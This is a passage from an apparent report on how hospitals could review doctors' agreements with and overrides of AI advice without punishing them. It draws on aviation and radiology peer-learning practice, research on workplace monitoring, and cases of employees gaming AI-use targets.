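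Hospitals should be careful about copying this kind of review. Pilots should almost always follow a TCAS advisory, so an airline can reasonably treat a deviation as a training need. A radiologist usually has time to examine the evidence, and no second machine depends on the radiologist following the AI. If Hall's hospital treated every override as a training need, it would encourage radiologists to conform to the AI, even if it never punished anyone.

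### Radiology's move from scores to shared cases

In the early 2000s, the American College of Radiology introduced RADPEER, a programme in which radiologists score one another's reports. When a radiologist compares a new scan with an older one, they also score their colleague's report on the older scan. A score of 1 means the radiologist agrees with the report. Higher scores record a disagreement, and the highest are for findings that a radiologist should rarely miss.

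Scoring gives a department numbers it can track, but it also gives radiologists a reason to be lenient. A bad score can embarrass a colleague or count against them in a professional review, and that colleague may score the reviewer's work next month. Radiologists also learn little from a score about why someone missed a tumour or how others could avoid the same mistake.

Many departments have therefore moved to "peer learning". Radiologists submit errors and good catches that others could learn from. The person who read the scan receives private feedback, and a coordinator removes the names before presenting the most useful cases at a meeting. Nobody scores the work, and the department keeps the cases separate from its assessments of individuals.

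Departments that have switched generally report that radiologists submit more useful cases and find the process less punitive. But most of this evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons within single departments, often by people who helped introduce the change. The departments may have added new software, reminders or targets at the same time. Staff who like the new system may be more likely to answer a survey about it, and those who distrust it may not want to tell their own department.

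A rise in submissions also doesn't show that radiologists are making fewer errors. Suppose a department makes 40 significant errors a year. Its radiologists record 5 of them under the scoring system and submit 30 under peer learning. The department now has six times as many errors to learn from, but it still makes 40 a year. A manager looking only at submissions might think the radiologists had become much worse.

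Peer learning can't replace a random sample for measuring errors, because radiologists choose which cases to submit. They may submit a rare, interesting mistake and leave out a routine one that happens every week. If Hall's department collected only the overrides that people found interesting, it would learn little about how often the AI was wrong or how often doctors wrongly accepted its advice.

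### Repeated mistakes, courts and distrust

Critics object that protection can hide someone who repeatedly makes poor decisions. If reviewers see every case without a name, they may not notice that one doctor made most of the mistakes.

A gatekeeper can deal with much of this problem by giving each doctor a code and looking for patterns. Suppose every doctor in a hospital group overrides the AI 40 times a year, and reviewers would consider one in ten overrides unjustified. By chance alone, about 4 in 100 doctors would have at least eight unjustified overrides, but fewer than 1 in 2,000 would have at least twelve. The gatekeeper could discuss the cases privately with a doctor who reached eight. If a doctor reached twelve, the gatekeeper could check whether harder cases explained the number and, if they did not, reveal the doctor's name.

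The hospital would have to publish these limits in advance. Otherwise, doctors might suspect an unspoken limit on overrides, as staff in Allegheny County did. Only unjustified overrides should count toward the limits, because a limit on all overrides would punish doctors for correcting a poor system. The gatekeeper should apply a similar limit to unjustified agreements.

Another objection is that an employer's promise not to punish staff does not bind a court. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company over the Überlingen collision. The EU regulation now directs countries to balance the needs of the courts with the need for safety information, but it does not exempt reports from criminal law. In the United States, *14 CFR 193.9* (2001) lets the FAA disclose protected safety information for a criminal investigation or prosecution. AVweb's *FOQA* lists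 fears that people suing an airline could obtain flight data and that employers could use it for discipline.

NASA reduces this risk by not keeping most reporters' names, so a court can't obtain them from NASA. A hospital has to keep names in its decision log because patients and later doctors need to know who made a decision and why, but it could remove them from the copies it uses for teaching.

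Deleting too much could also hurt the doctor. AVweb points out that if regulators can't use flight data against pilots, pilots may not be able to use it in their own defence. Hall might similarly want to show a court a careful reason for an override. The hospital should therefore keep Hall's original reason in the patient's record and the later discussion of whether it was a good reason in the learning file. Whether a court could obtain that file would depend on local law.

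Staff may also not believe the promise that they won't be punished. A European Commission review, five years after the EU regulation took effect, found that people were submitting more reports and that the reports had become more complete. But it also found difficulties in putting the just culture rules into practice. More reports are therefore weak evidence that staff feel safe, especially since the law requires some of them.

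Staff have better reason to trust a promise not to punish them if their employer can't easily break it. Pilots' representatives help write the rules for flight-data monitoring, and a colleague of the pilots usually controls access to names. A hospital could let its radiologists choose a similar gatekeeper, whose consent managers would need before identifying anyone. A single disciplinary case based on records kept for learning could still destroy this trust, so the hospital would also need a clear penalty for managers who misuse those records.

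### Reviewing Hall's overrides

To apply these ideas to AI, the hospital could start by keeping its learning file separate from its disciplinary records. The gatekeeper would copy selected cases into the learning file and replace each doctor's name with a code. Hall's manager could see what the department had learned, but not which doctor made each decision. If a patient complained, the hospital would open a separate investigation using the patient's record, as it would without the learning file.

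This separation would not make Hall anonymous to everyone, because colleagues in a small department may recognise a case from the image or the date. Hall might also distrust a gatekeeper who reports to the head of department. A gatekeeper from another hospital would know fewer of the people involved, but might understand less about local equipment and workload.

Reviewers should also look at cases where Hall agreed with the AI. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) argues that it makes no sense to demand an explanation only for disagreement when nobody knows in advance who is right. A doctor and an AI can both be wrong, and the AI's agreement can then make the doctor more confident in the mistake. Pozzi and colleagues call this "false confirmation", a term they take from Rosenbacke and colleagues (2025).

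A review that skipped agreements could miss most of the mistakes. Suppose that Hall's department makes 1,000 decisions with the AI, including 40 overrides. Reviewers check all the overrides and find that 8 were unjustified. They also check a random sample of 200 of the 960 agreements and find 10 that were unjustified. The estimated number among all the agreements is

960 × 10 ÷ 200 = 48.

The true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 90, but the agreements almost certainly contain more mistakes than the overrides. Overrides were more often unjustified than agreements (20 per cent compared with 5 per cent), but there were far fewer of them.

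The log should also let doctors record a decision that falls between agreeing with the AI and overriding it. Pozzi and colleagues describe a hypothetical 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers to monitor the patient without treatment, partly because the patient is stable and worried about bleeding. The AI's advice might lead the doctor to choose a short course of blood thinners instead. A log that offered only "agree" and "override" would not show that the advice had influenced the treatment without determining it.

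Pozzi and colleagues argue against using a standard procedure to settle every disagreement, because the AI's output and the doctor's judgment may be based on different evidence or give different weight to the same risks. A hospital can still review disagreements in a standard way afterwards, as long as reviewers are free to conclude that both choices were reasonable.

The reviewers should first see only what Hall knew at the time. Before learning the outcome, they would record whether Hall had examined the relevant evidence and given an adequate reason. They could comment afterwards but could not change their first judgment. The gatekeeper could then see whether the reviewers had criticised a decision only because it turned out badly.

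Hiding the AI's advice at first would help too. If a reviewer knows that the AI flagged a tumour, a faint density may look more suspicious than it did to Hall. The reviewer could read the film, record an opinion, and then look at the AI output and Hall's reason. This takes more time, so a hospital might do it only for a random sample.

Reviews should also happen while doctors still remember the case. For comparison, EASA's *AMC & GM to Part-SPA* (2025) says that offshore helicopter operators should check at least 80 per cent of significant flight-data events within 15 days of detecting them. A hospital could hold its first review within a similar time and add the outcome once it is known.

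*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related system for important decisions about advanced AI, such as whether to release a new model. A company would record who made the decision, who challenged it and how the decision-maker responded. An independent supervisor would see the full record. The public would see a summary that named the person responsible but not those who challenged the decision, so that junior staff could object without being punished for it later.

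Under the proposal, reviewers would also judge the decision rather than its outcome. They would ask whether the decision-maker had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered any warning in writing. The record would protect someone who made a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but not someone who ignored a warning without giving a reason.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want hospitals and other organisations to keep similar records when they use AI, but the rule on names is hard to apply when someone overrides the AI. A person who dismisses an AI warning has challenged the machine, which might justify keeping their name private. But that person has also made the final decision and overridden a warning, and the proposed public summary would name anyone who did that. A hospital could avoid this problem by publishing only totals and giving full records to an independent reviewer.

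The proposal is also untested, and three of its four authors work on tools for this kind of review, so they have an interest in its adoption. They acknowledge that too much personal exposure can lead to defensive decisions.

No known study has tested a complete non-punitive review of logged disagreements with AI. Researchers have tested some related measures, such as making people justify how they reached a judgment and asking radiologists to read a scan before seeing the AI's result. They have not shown whether doctors override an AI more appropriately when a gatekeeper keeps their names confidential, when reviewers also check cases where the doctor agreed with the AI, or when reviewers judge a doctor's reasons before learning the outcome.

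## Stress and loss of autonomy under electronic monitoring

Nobody yet knows how doctors would feel if reviewers regularly examined their logged disagreements with AI, even under rules that protected honest mistakes. Researchers know more about how people react when software records other kinds of work. These reactions could also affect judgment, because staff who feel stressed or distrusted may start working to satisfy whoever reads the record.

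### Averages from two meta-analyses

Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, combined 73 samples covering 17,512 people. They published a larger version in 2022, so the final figures may differ from those here. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined 70 samples, many from call centres or laboratories. Both teams reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link.

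| Average correlation with monitoring | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.10 |
| Performance | 0.05 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Rule-breaking | No separate figure | 0.09 |

Rule-breaking here means what psychologists call counterproductive work behaviour, such as wasting company resources, humiliating colleagues or browsing the internet for fun. The employees themselves or their co-workers reported it.

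These links are small. Suppose an employer monitors half of a large workforce and stress levels follow a bell curve. A correlation of 0.11 then means that the average stress of the two halves differs by

2 × 0.11 ÷ √(1 − 0.11²) ≈ 0.22 standard deviations.

If someone picked one monitored and one unmonitored worker at random, the monitored worker would be more stressed about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no link between monitoring and stress. Using Ravid and colleagues' figure of 0.19, it would be about 61 times in 100. Siegel and colleagues argue that even a small effect could seriously harm people who work under monitoring for years, but they had no long-term data to test this.

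Neither team found that monitoring improved performance overall, although employers usually justify it on those grounds. Ravid and colleagues did find a small positive link (0.11) between monitoring and how well people carried out their main tasks, as opposed to helping colleagues or learning.

The correlations can't show that monitoring caused the stress. Siegel and colleagues found an average correlation with stress of 0.16 in workplaces but 0.00 in laboratories. Almost all the laboratory studies were experiments, while most of the workplace studies compared people whose jobs may have differed in other ways. But laboratory tasks may be too mild to cause stress. In one study, students spent five minutes putting wooden pegs into a box, and their pay and careers did not depend on it.

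But workplace monitoring may be most common in jobs that are stressful for other reasons, because software can track simple, repetitive work most easily. Monitored staff would then be more stressed on average even if monitoring had no effect. Similarly, the pilots who felt accountable may have made fewer errors only because they were naturally careful.

Cause and effect could also be reversed. A company may install monitoring software because staff have been breaking rules. In surveys that ask people how closely their employer monitors them, those who already feel stressed may notice the monitoring more.

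### Purpose, intrusiveness and notice

Ravid and colleagues also compared monitoring according to the purpose workers had heard or could infer. "Attitudes" in the table covers measures such as job satisfaction, commitment and a sense of fairness.

| Purpose of monitoring | Attitudes | Main tasks | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging performance | −0.20 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Helping staff develop | 0.20 (not significant) | Too few studies | No studies |
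| Safety or record-keeping | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.16 (not significant) |
| None given | −0.27 (not significant) | −0.05 (not significant) | 0.19 |

People had worse attitudes when employers used monitoring to judge them. The estimate for developmental monitoring is encouraging but uncertain. It comes from only three samples, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.26 to 0.61. No study of developmental monitoring measured stress, so this work does not show that it is less stressful.

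A decision log can move to another row of the table when its purpose changes, even if the software stays the same. Dr Hall's hospital might introduce a log as a record for tracing errors, then later use the entries in Hall's annual appraisal. Explaining the reason for monitoring may not win people over. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, a summary of research, describes a study in which the usual justifications for heavy monitoring did not make a company seem more ethical.

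Intrusiveness has clearer effects. Ravid and colleagues found that more intrusive monitoring was associated with less felt autonomy (−0.22) and worse performance (−0.22). The link with stress was not significant, but only four samples had measured it. The researchers counted monitoring as more intrusive if it covered more kinds of behaviour, identified individuals instead of groups, or gave workers less control over it. By these standards, Hall's log would become more intrusive if the hospital added the time spent on each image or replaced department totals with names.

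Workers were more satisfied (0.38) and felt better supported (0.37) when employers told them more about the monitoring. Again, there were too few studies to draw any conclusion about stress. Jeske and Santuzzi surveyed 190 student workers for *Monitoring what and how* (2015) and found that close monitoring, such as cameras and phone recording, went with lower job satisfaction and less perceived control. Attitudes were worse still when the monitoring was unpredictable or focused on individuals.

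This is a problem for hospitals, because random checks are one of the best ways to find mistakes that a log misses. A hospital could announce that it will check 200 agreements every three months and explain how it will judge them, but it would have to keep secret which cases it will check. Jeske and Santuzzi's survey can't show whether doctors would still find this stressful.

The evidence conflicts on whether staff benefit from seeing their own data. Ravid and colleagues found that people with more control over how and when an employer monitored them had better attitudes (0.24) and a stronger sense of fairness (0.26). But Siegel and colleagues found a much stronger link between monitoring and stress when the system gave workers feedback (0.27) than when it didn't (−0.02).

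That second result may have little to do with feedback. All 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, while three of the four with feedback came from workplaces, where the link with stress was stronger anyway. The feedback may also have been unhelpful. Siegel and colleagues suggest that a monitoring system often just shows people how much work they have done, which doesn't help them do it better.

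Neither meta-analysis tested a right to reply to a record, which is different from being able to see it, but there is some reason to think it would help. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) surveyed 435 European online workers three times for *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*. They argue that removing data from its context is an overlooked influence on whether people comply with algorithmic surveillance or resist it. If Hall's entry said only "override, scan normal", Hall might want to add that the patient had been losing weight.

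Close monitoring is sometimes associated with better results. In call-centre studies described in *The Invisible Eye?*, employees who were assessed more frequently handled calls better. Deng, Lu and colleagues found in *The power of precision* that algorithmic monitoring in conventional jobs could make employees think their organisation was fairer. Someone who suspects a manager of favouritism may prefer a record that anyone can check.

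### Monitoring by algorithms and by people

Software records each entry in a decision log, and a person may judge it later. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) compared monitoring by software with monitoring by people in four experiments.

In the first, 107 people recalled a time when an AI monitored and evaluated them and a time when a person did. They reported less autonomy under the AI (2.81 versus 3.32 on a 7-point scale) and a stronger wish to resist, for example by avoiding the monitoring or trying to game it. This comparison is weak because people may have recalled very different situations.

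In the next two experiments, students met on Zoom and thought of themes for an amusement park while a research assistant or an AI supposedly watched. The setup was the same both times. The AI was only a Zoom account that the researchers had labelled "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, every group heard that it wasn't producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone on attractions for the park.

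| | Criticised the monitoring | Ideas per person |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, AI | 30.9% | 6.07 |
| Second experiment, person | 6.6% | 8.37 |
| Third experiment, AI | 11.7% | 6.18 |
| Third experiment, person | 0% | 7.74 |

In the second experiment, the assistant spoke to the students while the AI sent a written message, so in the third, all students received the same kind of written message. Those who believed an AI was watching still produced about 20 per cent fewer ideas. They also felt less autonomous, but this did not explain the difference. Schlund and Zitek suggest that some students may have found it harder to concentrate.

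The fourth experiment tested whether changing the purpose of the monitoring would help. Researchers asked 814 people to imagine selling products by phone for a company that analysed a sample of their calls to evaluate staff or to give them feedback for their development. Both scales ran from 1 to 7.

| Purpose | Who analyses the calls | Felt autonomy | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Algorithm | 2.49 | 5.20 |
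| Evaluation | Person | 2.85 | 4.92 |
| Development | Algorithm | 3.18 | 4.34 |
| Development | Person | 3.03 | 4.55 |

People felt significantly less autonomous under the algorithm when the purpose was evaluation. They also reported a stronger intention to quit, but that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.072). Neither difference was significant when the purpose was development.

A developmental purpose removed the algorithm's disadvantage, but people still felt fairly constrained. Average autonomy was below the midpoint of 4 in every group, and the average intention to quit was above it. Since everyone imagined some monitoring, the experiment can't show how much autonomy people would have felt without it. Participants also knew the purpose only from what the company told them. Schlund and Zitek warn that an employer could face a strong backlash if it promised development and then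 used the data for evaluation.

*Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) reports five experiments in which people accepted tracking more readily when only technology was involved, because they worried less about being judged. Raveendhran and Fast argue that tracking is easier to accept when it feels like information than when it feels like control.

These results are compatible if people dislike being evaluated by an algorithm but welcome private feedback from one. Hall might be happy with software that privately pointed out a habit of dismissing correct warnings, but could find it much more threatening if it also sent Hall's manager a score.

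### Four ways to meet an override target

Suppose an AI is right about 900 of the 1,000 films a radiology unit reads and wrong about 100. The doctors override it 150 times, correctly in 60 cases and wrongly in 90, so they make 870 correct decisions. Managers then tell the unit that its 15 per cent override rate is too high and set a limit of 10 per cent, so the doctors must record 50 fewer overrides.

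The managers hope the doctors will stop rejecting good advice. But the doctors could also meet the limit by accepting more bad advice, perhaps because some of their best catches are based on faint signs and are hard to defend.

They might instead record agreement but act on their disagreement. Hall could click "agree" when the AI calls a film normal, then phone the patient's family doctor and suggest a CT scan.

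Doctors could also change their first reading in a system where they enter it before seeing the AI output. Hall might glance at the AI result on a colleague's screen and type in the same answer, or edit the first reading afterwards.

| What the doctors change in 50 cases | Correct decisions out of 1,000 | What a log with first readings would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Stop rejecting right advice | 920 | 50 more switches to the AI's answer |
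| Stop rejecting wrong advice | 820 | 50 more switches to the AI's answer |
| Record agreement with wrong advice but act on their own view | 870 | 50 more switches, which later scans may contradict |
| Make their first reading match wrong advice | 820 | 50 more cases of apparently independent agreement |

The override rate falls to exactly 10 per cent in all four cases. A manager who looks only at that figure couldn't tell a unit that made 50 more correct decisions from one that made 50 fewer.

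First readings would show that the doctors were changing their minds more often, but not whether they did so because the AI had persuaded them or because they were afraid of missing the target. An independent panel could tell good changes from bad ones by checking a random sample of recorded agreements. Before the target, 40 of the 850 agreements were wrong, so a sample of 200 would contain about nine errors. If the doctors stopped rejecting wrong advice, 90 of 900 agreements would be wrong, and a sample of the same size would contain about 20.

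The panel would find the same 20 errors if doctors had only pretended to agree with the AI. The hospital would have to compare the log with scan orders to discover that the patients had received the right care after all. Even then, a phone call to another doctor might not be recorded.

Copied first readings are the hardest to detect. A log that kept every version of an entry would show that Hall had edited the first reading after seeing the AI output, but not that Hall had looked at someone else's screen. A confidential rereading without the AI might suggest that the recorded answer wasn't Hall's own, though people also read the same film differently on different days.

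A hospital might use first readings to measure how often its doctors and the AI independently reach the same answer. If doctors copied the AI, they would hide any disagreement, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that two separate readers had confirmed each other. It might then decide that it needed fewer checks.

Targets can affect managers as well. Siegel and colleagues cite research in which supervisors complained that they had to meet performance indicators even when doing so had bad side effects. The head of the radiology unit may therefore have little reason to ask how the doctors got the rate down. Siegel and colleagues also cite evidence that employees concentrate on the parts of their work that their employer monitors and neglect the rest, much as baseball umpires adjusted their calls when the league changed how it graded them.

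### Employers that count AI use

No known study has tested an override target, but companies have begun to set targets for how much employees use AI. Gong, Hou and colleagues (*When Less Is More*, 2026) studied a large medical-device company that told roughly 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. The rule led more people to try the assistant, but monthly queries per person clustered at 200, and 31 per cent of queries were repeats or were unrelated to work.

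The company later revised the incentives and lowered the target to 100. It did this at different times in different branches, so Gong and colleagues could compare branches that had changed with those that hadn't yet. The number of queries fell by 30 per cent, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90 per cent of the decline. If both percentages apply to the same starting total, then of every 100 queries before the change,

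27 of the 31 wasted queries disappeared, and
3 of the 69 useful ones did.

The estimated fall in useful queries was not statistically significant. Monthly sales per sales employee rose by 7 per cent, which suggests that the old target had been taking up employees' time. The researchers can't fully separate the effect of the lower target from that of the other incentive changes.

Gong and colleagues could recognise much of the gaming because the company kept the text of the queries. Insincere agreement with an AI is harder to spot, since a click on "agree" looks the same whether or not the doctor means it. The employees risked little by sending a pointless query, whereas a doctor who accepts bad advice may harm a patient. That risk should make doctors more reluctant to game a target, at least when they are confident that the AI is wrong.

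Press reports suggest that similar pressure is spreading among office workers and software engineers. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that some employers require staff to spend a set amount of time on AI platforms or use a set number of tokens, the small pieces of text that AI systems process. Hale's *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (2026) reports that employees feel this pressure even when AI slows them down, and that some lie about how much it has helped.

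Amazon ranked staff by their activity on an AI platform until it shut the ranking down. Employees had quickly learned to raise their scores with useless tasks, according to *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) treats the ranking as a warning against rewarding quantity. Some companies now try to measure something other than quantity. The cybersecurity firm Mimecast grades employees on AI but gives no credit for saving time (Stoller, *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, 2026).

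虎嗅网 also reports that 26 Meta employees sued the company, alleging that it considered their AI activity when choosing whom to lay off. They say Meta kept counting during sick and maternity leave, which lowered their scores.

These employers measure how much people use AI, not whether they agree with it. But an employee who knows the company wants more AI use may worry that frequent overrides will look uncooperative. Some screeners in Allegheny County already feared being accused of not using their tool.

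### How far the results apply to professionals

Siegel and colleagues note that many of the participants in monitoring research were students or clerical workers, and that half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier. Call-centre work is highly standardised and often scripted. The telephone job in Schlund and Zitek's study was hypothetical, and van Zoonen and colleagues surveyed people who find work online, many of whom may never meet a manager.

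Siegel and colleagues left out much of the research on clinicians because they considered it too narrow to compare with a whole job. Many of those studies tracked whether hospital staff cleaned their hands. Overriding an AI's reading of an X-ray also differs from skipping handwashing, because it may prevent a mistake, while nearly everyone agrees that staff should wash their hands.

The same problem limits what hospitals can learn from a field experiment on airline captains by Gosnell and colleagues, which Siegel and colleagues describe. Monitored captains cut their fuel use most when they had a specific target, so monitoring and targets can change how experienced professionals with a lot of discretion behave. But an airline can measure fuel precisely and usually wants to use less of it. A hospital can't assume that fewer overrides are better, because the right number depends on how often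 the AI is wrong.

Professional norms could make doctors, lawyers and judges react either more or less strongly to monitoring than call-centre workers do. People who regard independent judgment as the core of their job may resent a log in which the AI's answer is the standard. But radiologists already sign their reports and expect colleagues to read them, so another record might bother them less. Their duty to patients also gives them a reason to disagree with the AI that few telephone sales staff have, though it may make an override that goes wrong harder to bear.

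A hospital could test whether its log causes stress by introducing it in different departments at different times, as the medical-device company did with its lower target. It would survey doctors confidentially about stress and autonomy before and after each launch. If stress rose only in the departments that had the log, the log would be the likely cause. A panel could also reread a sample of films from the same weeks to check whether the doctors were catching fewer of the AI's errors.
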